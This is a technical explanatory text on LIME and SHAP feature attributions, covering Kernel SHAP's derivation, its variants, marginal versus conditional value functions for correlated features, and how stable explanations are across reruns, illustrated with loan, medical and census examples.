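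For refused applicants, Sundararajan and Najmi go further and suggest choosing a reference person who matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then score zero, so the explanation contains only things the applicant could act on. This is sensible for advice, but an auditor looking for age discrimination would need a different reference. A background of people who closely resemble the applicant can also hide some effects. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that a background centred on the case being explained gives nonzero scores only for functions with strong non-linearity or evenness (similar outputs on either side of the centre), so a steep but linear effect of debt would score zero.

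A large and varied background can also hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly proved that the marginal scores are the average of the scores computed against each background record separately. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, they explained a prediction of 210 rentals, and the hour of day got an average attribution of only 3 because its positive and negative scores largely cancelled out. Yet hour had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

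The average is also uncertain if the background is a small sample. With 100 records, the average score for hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. The interval was 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. Merrick and Taly note that the official Kernel SHAP software displayed a warning when users supplied more than 100 records. They advise choosing the background to suit the question and reporting the spread of the scores along with the average.

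### Kernel SHAP as a version of LIME

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values if it drops the penalty on complexity and weights the coalitions differently. *Kernel SHAP* minimises

Σ π(s) · (v(S) − φ₀ − Σφᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over coalitions S, and the inner sum over the features in S. The weight π(s) depends only on the number of features in S. The fit must also match the model exactly for the empty and full coalitions.

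The right weights follow from comparing two features, i and j. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score yields one equation. Subtracting j's equation from i's removes every coalition that contains both features, as well as the term for the fixed total. The result is

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ π(t + 1) · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})] / Σ π(t + 1)

where T runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature and t is the size of T. So the difference between two scores is a weighted average of the effect of swapping j for i. The Shapley formula also leads to such an average: it takes the mean effect of the swap for each size of T and then gives every size equal weight. In the loan example, swapping income for debt adds 0.10 when history is absent and 0.10 when it is present, and 0.10 is indeed the difference between 0.275 and 0.175.

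For the regression to do the same, every size must have the same total weight. There are C(M − 2, s − 1) coalitions of size s that contain i but not j, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weight of each must therefore be proportional to 1/C(M − 2, s − 1). Apart from a constant factor, this equals the kernel that Lundberg and Lee published:

π(s) = (M − 1)/[C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

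The differences between the scores now match the Shapley values, and so does their total, so the scores themselves must match.

With three features, the kernel is 1/3 for every coalition of one or two features, and the regression is easy to do by hand. History adds 0 on its own and 0.10 when added to the other two features. With the total fixed at 0.50, only these two values affect history's score, and the least-squares fit is their midpoint, 0.05. Income scores 0.175, the midpoint of 0.10 and 0.25, and debt scores 0.275, the midpoint of 0.20 and 0.35, as before.

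The kernel divides by zero at s = 0 and s = M, so the weights there are infinite and the regression has to pass through both points. This forces φ₀ to equal the value of the empty coalition and the scores to add up to the prediction minus φ₀, which guarantees local accuracy. Software can use these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before it fits the rest, or it can replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million, as *shapr* (2025) describes.

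The kernel is symmetric. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014. The documentation of Alibi, another explanation library, gives the intuition that one learns most about a feature by removing only that feature or all the others. LIME's weights fall steadily as more components are removed, so a nearly empty text gets little weight. Kernel SHAP gives a nearly empty text as much weight as a nearly complete one, so the method is not local in LIME's sense of staying close to the input.

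In the two-word text from LIME's worked example, A adds 0.4 or 0.6 to the score and B adds 0.1 or 0.3, depending on whether the other word is already present. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.50 for A and 0.20 for B.

| | A | B | Constant | Total for the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| LIME, unequal weights | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

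Equal weights happen to give the same coefficients as Kernel SHAP here, but the total does not match the model's 0.90. The coefficients differ when three components interact. If a model outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but an equal-weight regression gives each word 1/4. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared LIME's kernel with the Shapley kernel on a decision tree that used all ten features, and some estimated effects changed direction between the two.

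With many features, Kernel SHAP has to sample the coalitions. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a procedure that draws a size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(M − s)], where M is the number of features, then draws a random coalition of that size. With ten features, 39% of the draws have one or nine members, although only 2% of the possible coalitions do. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. In a four-feature example with 1,000 repeated estimates at each of five sample sizes, their formula predicted the spread of the estimates well, even with 256 draws.

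For M features, the SHAP library evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions per prediction by default, enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. Since version 0.47.0, its Kernel SHAP also selects the top ten features by default. With 11 features, it therefore returns an incomplete explanation unless the user changes this setting, even though it evaluates enough coalitions for an exact one. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more.

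### Permutation, Linear, Tree and Deep SHAP

*Permutation sampling* averages over a random selection of the orders in the table. The average is correct in expectation, and the error again falls with the square root of the number of orders. Pairing each order with its reverse greatly reduces the error. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single pair gives exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. The loan example meets this condition. The order I, D, H gives these features 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, its reverse gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the averages are 0.175, 0.275 and 0.05. A single pair is not exact for the model that needs three words at once, because it gives half the credit to the word that is first in the order, half to the last, and none to the middle one.

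*Linear SHAP* needs no sampling. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the marginal attribution is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of feature i)

If each £1,000 of debt adds 0.01 to a score and the average debt is £10,000, an applicant who owes £30,000 gets an attribution of 0.20 for debt. An applicant with average debt gets zero however large the weight is, so the attribution is not the slope. φ₀ is the model's output for an input with average features. Lundberg and Lee give φ₀ as the model's constant term, which is right only if the feature means, each multiplied by its weight, add up to zero. For logistic regression, Linear SHAP is exact for the log odds but not for the probability.

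*Tree SHAP* works on decision trees and on sums of trees, including the gradient boosting models that many banks use. It tracks how coalitions of different sizes divide at each tree's splits, so it doesn't have to list every coalition. It can then add up the results across trees, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. The scores are exact for whichever of two value functions is used. The *path-dependent* version follows both branches when a split tests an absent feature and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. The *interventional* version uses background data as Kernel SHAP does. Mayer and Wüthrich note that Tree SHAP usually gives different results from the sampling methods, mainly because of the choice of value function.

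*Deep SHAP*, which builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT, is a fast approximation for neural networks. It calculates Shapley values for the network's small components and multiplies them backwards through the layers, much as the chain rule combines derivatives. The result is exact for a linear network, but a single non-linear unit can make it inexact. For example, suppose a unit outputs 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. With both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0 for both, the output is 1. If either input is returned to 0, the output is 0, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Deep SHAP instead splits the output in proportion to the weights, giving 2/3 and 1/3.

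Deep SHAP can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, with a reference of 0. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then the third, Deep SHAP returns 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values are 1/3 each for both networks.

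The following comparison assumes that the value function and background data stay fixed.

| Method | Models | Exact? | Same result on a rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions or all orders | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP with sampled coalitions | Any | Generally not | Only with a fixed seed |
| Permutation sampling | Any | Generally not, but paired orders are exact without interactions above two features | Only with a fixed seed, unless the estimate is exact |
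| Linear SHAP | Linear | Yes, for marginal SHAP | Yes |
| Tree SHAP | Trees and sums of trees | Yes, for the chosen value function | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | Only in special cases, such as linear networks | Yes |

Deep SHAP can thus repeat the same error on every run. Similarly, a fixed seed makes the sampling methods draw the same coalitions or orders each time, but it doesn't bring the estimate closer to the exact value, and another seed would give different scores. Even Linear SHAP and the interventional version of Tree SHAP will return different scores if an analyst draws a new background sample for each run.

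## What happens when features are correlated?

Features are correlated in most real data. For example, people with higher incomes tend to borrow more. To find out what one feature contributes, LIME and SHAP usually vary it without changing the features correlated with it. SHAP users can avoid this by choosing another value function, but the scores then measure something different, and researchers disagree about which quantity SHAP should measure.

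### Off-data inputs

When features are correlated, SHAP can create *off-data inputs*, which resemble nothing in the training data. Suppose a hospital's model uses a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. To explain a prediction for a man, SHAP considers the coalition in which only his sex is present, and takes the pregnancy status from the background data. If the background record belongs to a pregnant woman, the model has to score a pregnant man. Training did nothing to make the model's output for such an input sensible, but SHAP still uses that output to compute the explanation.

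LIME's version for tabular data can break all the correlations between features. Kernel SHAP takes the values of all absent features from the same background record, so these features keep their correlations with one another, but not with the features that are present.

The problem is especially serious when one feature is calculated from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. When SHAP treats only the product as absent, almost any value it substitutes will contradict the other two features. A loan model that uses debt, income and the ratio between them has the same problem. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for images of handwritten digits, SHAP keeps some pixels of one digit and fills in the rest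 from others, which produces patchworks that don't look like handwritten digits.

Other measures of feature importance share this weakness. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) criticises methods that shuffle a feature's values across records, because the results depend heavily on how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find extrapolation errors in all non-trivial approaches to variable importance and propose three alternatives that reduce or eliminate them.

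### One model, two sets of scores

*Marginal SHAP*, the usual version, draws the absent features regardless of the present ones. *Conditional SHAP* draws them only from cases that share the present features' values, so the man's missing pregnancy status would always be "not pregnant". The two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Here S is the coalition and R is the set of absent features. Lowercase letters stand for the input's values and capitals for random draws.

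One example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second feature. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1).

| Coalition | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row, where x₂ is present and x₁ is absent. Marginal SHAP averages x₁ over all cases and gets 0. Conditional SHAP averages x₁ over only the cases in which x₂ is 1. For these features, that average is the correlation times x₂, or 0.8. This follows from the formula for normal distributions that *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) uses. Each score is the mean of a feature's contribution when it is added first and when it is added second.

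| Feature | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 |
| x₂ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4 |

Conditional SHAP gives 40% of the credit to x₂, even though the model ignores that feature. Knowing that x₂ is 1 makes a high x₁ likely, so x₂ helps to predict the model's output.

Marginal SHAP looks clearly better here only because this model follows the same simple rule everywhere. With x₁ fixed at 1, marginal SHAP draws an x₂ below −1 about 16% of the time, whereas only about 0.1% of real cases with x₁ = 1 have such a low x₂. Suppose a second model also outputs x₁, except that it outputs 0 when the two features differ by 2 or more, which happens in only 0.2% of real cases. The marginal scores for x₁ and x₂ change from 1 and 0 to 0.80 and 0.20, while the conditional scores stay at 0.60 and 0.40. The second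 model does use x₂, but almost all of x₂'s marginal score comes from inputs that hardly ever occur. People can also deliberately build models whose explanations look harmless when the explanation method relies on such inputs.

### The causal argument for marginal SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but Kernel SHAP approximated it with the marginal one, assuming that features are independent. Aas and colleagues accepted the definition and looked for a better approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the conditional definition is wrong and that the marginal function is the right one to use.

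They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. In the world, income and debt may affect each other or have a common cause. In the model, the entered numbers cause the output, and an analyst can change one of them while leaving the others alone. The theory of causality calls this an *intervention*. If an analyst sets x₂ to 1, x₁ keeps its usual distribution and the average output is 0, which is the marginal value. The conditional value of 0.8 comes from *observing* that x₂ is 1, which also gives information about x₁. The analyst doesn't need to know what causes what in the outside world, because the question is only about the model.

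Frye and colleagues reply that although an analyst can enter any numbers, a neural network's response to an impossible input, such as a pregnant man, may be arbitrary. The causal argument shows that marginal SHAP measures a well-defined property of the function, but not that the function's response to impossible inputs helps to explain its output for a real patient. The objection has little force for a linear model, since changing one feature has the same effect whatever the others are.

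The experiments on the two sides can't settle whether marginal or conditional scores are better, because each tests how well the methods compute a quantity that the researchers had already chosen. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models, including some trained on smartphone sensor data, and treated the Linear SHAP formula's attributions as correct. That formula gives marginal scores, so the test was bound to favor marginal SHAP. Aas and colleagues treated the exact conditional scores as correct, and found that their conditional estimates were closer to those scores than Kernel SHAP's on a linear model with three normally distributed features once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

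### The argument for staying within the data

Frye and colleagues ran a more informative test, using data they had generated so that they knew the correct answer. The data had 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all 20 values are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five values are close to 0 and the rest are close to 1, or the reverse. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting outliers, classified every record correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should therefore give its five highest scores to the first five features.

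Marginal SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP erred because it mixed records near 0 with records near 1 when explaining an outlier, which created new outliers.

Marginal SHAP's scores don't tell the user what is unusual about this record, which is the natural question to ask of an outlier detector. They do arguably describe the model accurately, because the forest treats these mixtures as outliers. The task consists entirely of spotting broken correlations, so the error rates are weak evidence about a loan model.

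Frye and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much each drug added to accuracy on average. The conditional scores, averaged over the data, agreed with these gains. Conditional SHAP can therefore show which features carry information about an outcome if the model predicts it well.

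### Questions about the model and questions about the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application, because marginal SHAP is true to the model and conditional SHAP is true to the data. The paper uses loan default as one example and considers being true to the model best for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting in which people use it, which is unhelpful for judging its effects on real populations.

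The difference matters when auditing a model for discrimination. Suppose a loan model doesn't use the applicant's sex but does use something closely correlated with it. Marginal SHAP gives sex a score of zero. Conditional SHAP gives it some credit, which could alert an auditor to the proxy. But Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this credit could also lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that the model violates a ban on using sex. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, but conditional SHAP gave them nonzero scores. Both points are valid, because a conditional score doesn't distinguish direct use of a feature from use of a proxy. An auditor who needs to tell them apart can also check the marginal score.

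Conditional scores are also a poor guide to what someone should change. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y with three equally common cases, in which (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional score of y from 16.1 to −7.9. This is because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which adds 100 to the output, whereas y = 1 leaves x uncertain. A reader could easily take the negative score to mean that increasing y lowers the output.

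### Difficulties with both choices

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice a "catch-22". Marginal SHAP depends on off-data inputs, while conditional SHAP requires a model of how all the features are related and a decision about which features to include. That decision affects the scores even when the added features are redundant. If an exact copy of x₂ is added to the two-feature example and the model ignores both, the conditional score of x₁ falls from 0.60 to 0.47. x₂ and its copy get 0.27 each, so together they now outscore x₁, the only feature that affects the output.

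Causal knowledge can reduce this problem. *Asymmetric* Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so they no longer satisfy the symmetry axiom. If x₁ causes x₂, the scores in the original example are 1 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, they are 0.2 and 0.8. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies this approach to genetic data. The "catch-22" paper describes it as a significant limitation that the scores depend heavily on which causal relationships the analyst assumes.

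Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness of Shapley values meaningless in practice. Even conditional SHAP has several versions, because analysts have to decide which records count as sharing a feature's value. If they require an exact match and no two records share a value, then any single feature identifies the record. Whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same score. In the example, both features would score 0.5. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give all ten features equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting records as matches if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but the scores changed depending on which cutoff they used.

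Some researchers prefer to compare the input with a single reference record. This guarantees a score of zero for features that the model ignores, and it doesn't require estimating the correlations between features. But mixing values from the two records can still produce an unrealistic input.

### Estimating conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP needs the distribution of the absent features for every coalition, and analysts seldom know these distributions. Aas and colleagues compared several ways to estimate them. One assumes that the features are jointly normal. Another gives more weight to training records that resemble the input on the present features. This second method works well with up to about three present features, but with more, too few records are similar. They therefore also combined the two methods, using similar records for small coalitions and the normal distribution for larger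 ones.

In a test with ten skewed, correlated features, the average error per score was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP, 0.38 for the normal distribution, 0.31 for similar records and 0.20 for the combination. Tree SHAP's error was also 1.18, although the version tested was meant to partly account for dependence. These errors are measured against the exact conditional scores, so they don't show that Kernel SHAP is inaccurate when the goal is marginal SHAP. No method was best for every kind of data. Using a normal distribution worked well for normally distributed features, but using similar records worked better when the features formed two clusters.

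Aas and colleagues also explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features derived from customers' account balances and transactions. Kernel SHAP and the combined method largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the rest, but differed greatly on two that were strongly correlated with others. For one customer, the same group of features raised the estimated risk most according to the combined method and lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the exact conditional scores for this customer, so the example doesn't show how accurate either estimate is.

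Recent work has added more estimators but few ways to measure their error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that research on conditional Shapley importance has focused almost entirely on point estimates. It finds that neither of two packages, shapr and xplainfi, supplies confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importance. The paper develops an approach for global importance but does not settle how uncertain the explanation of a single prediction is. *RelShap* (2026) considers cases where one feature determines another, as a postcode determines a town. In its linear example, half of the second feature's marginal score moves to the first.

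Users may choose between marginal and conditional scores without realising it. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026), the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal scores, while shapr estimates conditional ones. Two analysts with the same model and data could therefore report scores of 1 and 0 or of 0.6 and 0.4, depending on which package they used.

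### The same model in another population

Suppose a bank uses the same model in two regions where the correlation between features differs. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the input (1, 1), the conditional SHAP scores are 1 − ρ/2 for x₁ and ρ/2 for x₂, where ρ is the correlation, so the same input gets different scores in the two regions.

| Correlation | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
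| −0.8 | 1 and 0 | 1.4 and −0.4 |
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Two applicants in different regions with identical records and predictions would get different conditional explanations, because these explanations also depend on the other applicants in each region. A bank could not reuse one region's attribution scores in the other, even though the model is the same.

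Marginal scores are less sensitive to correlations. They don't depend on correlations if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, but they can if features interact. An example is the model x₁ × x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the input is (1, 1). If the features are independent, the average output is 0.25 and each feature gets a marginal score of 0.375. If they are always equal, the average output is 0.5 and each score falls to 0.25.

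Conditional SHAP has an advantage when the population stays the same but the model changes. Frye and colleagues point out that any two models with the same outputs on real data get the same conditional scores, because conditional SHAP evaluates them only on such data. Their marginal scores can differ, because marginal SHAP also uses inputs unlike the real data, and the models may respond differently to those.

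## How much does an explanation vary when the model is fixed?

For a given model, input and value function, there is only one set of exact SHAP scores and one set of coefficients that LIME would reach with unlimited samples. But both methods usually estimate these numbers from random samples, so a rerun gives slightly different ones. Small changes to the input can also alter an explanation, sometimes for good reason.

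### Rerunning LIME

Each LIME run draws new altered copies of the input and fits a new surrogate. In a simple case, one can calculate how much this matters. With the default settings for tables and a wide kernel, the coefficient for debt is roughly the model's average output for samples in the applicant's debt bin minus its average output for the rest. About 1,250 of the 5,000 samples fall in that bin. If the surrogate typically misses the model's output by 0.2, the coefficient's standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

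0.2 × √(1/1,250 + 1/3,750) ≈ 0.0065

An error of that size is small relative to a coefficient of 0.20, but it can change the coefficient's rank. Suppose that with unlimited samples the coefficients would be 0.20 for debt and 0.19 for income. A single run would rank income above debt about 14% of the time, and two runs would give different orders about 24% of the time.

The kernel weights can make LIME's sampling noise worse, because fewer samples then determine the fit. If a narrow kernel gives real weight to only 200 of the 5,000 samples, the standard error is about five times as large, unless the surrogate also fits much better in the smaller region. Ribeiro and colleagues had credited the weights in 2016 with making LIME fairly robust to sampling noise.

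Later tests gave mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on the same case from an artificial dataset, the top three features varied. But for one newsgroup post, all 100 runs picked the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. The same five features, which included race and age, came up consistently. Sampling noise probably matters little when a few features clearly dominate, and a lot when several are close in importance.

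Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* that many users run LIME once and never notice that its explanations vary between runs. They proposed two indices to measure this variation. The *Variables Stability Index* is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. For example, if two runs select debt, income and credit history, and a third selects debt, income and the loan amount, the three pairs of runs share 100%, 67% and 67% of their features, and the index is 78 out of 100. The *Coefficients Stability Index* compares the coefficients that different runs give to the same feature and checks whether they are statistically equal. Very noisy coefficients can pass this check because they are hard to tell apart statistically.

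Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much LIME and SHAP explanations of the same predictions changed between runs. A random forest used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and Patel explained its predictions for 120 people several times. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME with 5,000 samples per run and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 sampled coalitions. Age's share of the total attribution typically changed five times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs. The median top-3 overlap was 1 for both methods, which means that the top three features were the same in at least half of the comparisons but could have differed in the rest.

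Drawing more samples reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many. In the example above, LIME would need about 16,000 samples to put debt ahead of income in 97.5% of runs. If the gap between them were 0.001 instead of 0.01, it would need 1.6 million. S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang introduced in 2021, automates the process. According to *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, 2026), it uses statistical tests to keep adding samples until the explanation stabilises, which takes more computation. When two features are almost tied, reporting a tie would take less computation and be more informative.

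Other repairs change how LIME works. DLIME replaces the random samples with real training records from a cluster near the input. It gives the same explanation every time, but Visani and colleagues warn that it may approximate the model badly where training records are scarce. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable explanation whose surrogate still fits the model well enough locally, so the user has to decide how much fit to give up. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced the linear surrogate with decision trees and random forests on network-intrusion data, and report better stability and an R² close to 1. But a tree can memorise the samples used to fit it, so a near-perfect R² is convincing only if it is measured on fresh samples. A forest also doesn't give the user one signed coefficient per feature, as a linear surrogate does.

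### Rerunning SHAP

Kernel SHAP's scores vary with the random choice of coalitions and background data. A marginal SHAP score is an average over background records. If a feature's score has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across those records, its average over 100 random records has a standard error of about 0.01, which is enough to reorder features whose scores are close.

Hwang and colleagues, whose study supplied the example of Alice's rejected loan, used four datasets to test how much SHAP explanations vary when the model is fixed. They trained five types of model on each dataset: decision trees, random forests, gradient boosting, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. For each test case they ran SHAP five times, which gives ten pairs of explanations to compare. Each run used a new set of 100 background examples, a number common in SHAP's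 own tutorials. The results below are for FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP and randomly chosen backgrounds.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs with different top-three lists | Pairs with different leading features | Cases in which the five runs disagree on the leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
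| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, most of the disagreement was about which features came second and third. On Give Me Some Credit, a lender that ran SHAP twice on each borrower would name a different main reason for more than two in five of them. Longer lists are also less stable. On German Credit, averaged over four ways of choosing the background, the share of pairs with different lists rose from 14% for the top two features to 46% for the top five.

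By contrast, when Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between scores, the share of pairs that exceeded their randomised baseline rounded to 0% for every model and dataset. They conclude that distances can make explanations look more stable than they are, but their two baselines are not equally demanding. The baseline for distances assumes that the scores total 0.4, which puts the lowest threshold for Give Me Some Credit at about 0.125. If the absolute values of a borrower's scores add up to less than 0.05 in both runs, the distance between the two explanations cannot reach 0.125, however much they disagree. Such small scores are plausible in a dataset where only 6.7% of borrowers ran into serious payment trouble.

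For top-three lists, the baseline is a randomly perturbed ranking, which sets a low threshold. On German Credit the threshold is a Jaccard distance of 0.298, and changing one feature in a list produces a distance of 0.5, so exceeding the threshold means only that the lists differ by at least one feature. Hwang and colleagues also chose the amount of perturbation to match the variation they had observed, so the baseline is not an independent standard. The percentages in the table are still informative because they count real changes in the lists.

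Hwang and colleagues suggest that the rankings change so often because many scores are close together. If so, the scores themselves may be accurate enough for an analyst who treats near-ties as ties. Unstable rankings are a much more serious problem for a customer who receives only an ordered list of reasons.

Alice's results show both close scores and large changes. These are her six main features over five runs:

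| Feature | Median score | Range | Runs in which it made the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 |

The score for existing credit lines was 21 times as high in one run as in another, so near-ties can't fully account for the variation. But Alice's case is extreme, and for the median applicant in the same dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

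A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation, as Alice's did when the model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6) and found that the uncertain ones generally had less stable explanations. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the rankings for confident predictions varied as much or more for several types of model. A possible reason is that confident predictions of low risk have small scores for every feature, so features with adjacent ranks have similar scores.

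Hwang and colleagues also compared the variation from rerunning SHAP with the variation from retraining the model. Retraining generally caused more variation on the two small datasets, and rerunning SHAP caused more on the two large ones. A bank with tens of thousands of records could therefore get unstable explanations even if its model barely changes between training runs.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the background and the coalitions, because the software's random seed did not control all of the coalition sampling. But for the three datasets with at most ten features, the budget was large enough to cover every coalition, which suggests that the background was the main source of variation there. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP used only 1,024 of them. Even with the whole training set as background, the top-three lists for the two neural networks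 differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for most ways of choosing the background.

Conditional SHAP estimates also vary between runs, because they too rely on sampling. On the Diabetes dataset, repeated conditional estimates for an FT-Transformer gave different top-three feature lists in 14% of pairs of runs, compared with 26% for marginal SHAP. The two estimators had different sampling budgets, so the gap may not be due to conditioning.

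### Making SHAP more stable

The scores vary less with a larger background. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49% with 100 background examples to 19% with 1,600. But each explanation then requires about 1.6 million model outputs instead of 100,000. Even with 100 examples, a single run of explanations for the 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

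Averaging several runs has a similar effect. If SHAP covers every coalition, the average of five runs with 100 different background examples each equals the result of one run with all 500. Separate runs also show how much the scores vary. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting that variation, along with how often each feature makes the top three, instead of presenting one run as the explanation.

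In 2021, Slack and colleagues proposed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give a range of plausible values for each attribution. Hwang and colleagues note that the evaluation of these methods did not address disagreement between rankings. If debt's range is 0.15 to 0.25 and income's is 0.14 to 0.24, a user can see that their order is uncertain but not how often it would change. The ranges describe sampling error, so a user can't tell from them whether the background data is unsuitable.

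Better sampling can reduce the error without sampling more coalitions. Leverage-score sampling, which Musco and Witter proposed in 2025, is more likely to pick the coalitions that most influence Kernel SHAP's regression. It is still random, and it doesn't reduce variation that comes from the background data.

*Compress then explain* (CTE) instead changes the background, using a small set of real records whose distribution closely matches the full data. On Give Me Some Credit with FT-Transformer, it reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%, but on German Credit and Diabetes, the rates were slightly higher than with random backgrounds.

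Summarising the background with k-means makes reruns much more similar, but it changes the value function. Suppose a cluster contains one borrower with no missed payments and another with four, and the model predicts a risk of 0.05 for up to two missed payments and 0.45 for more. The average prediction for the two borrowers is 0.25, but the cluster's centre has two missed payments, so SHAP would use 0.05 in every run.

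Hwang and colleagues compared the scores with reference scores computed from the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 with k-means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 with random backgrounds. With k-means, the top-three list differed from the reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For the decision tree, the rate was 89% with k-means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random backgrounds. The results for trees are the most reliable, because some of the neural networks produced slightly different outputs in the reference runs, which may explain part of the difference in their scores.

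### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They measured this with a *local Lipschitz* estimate:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

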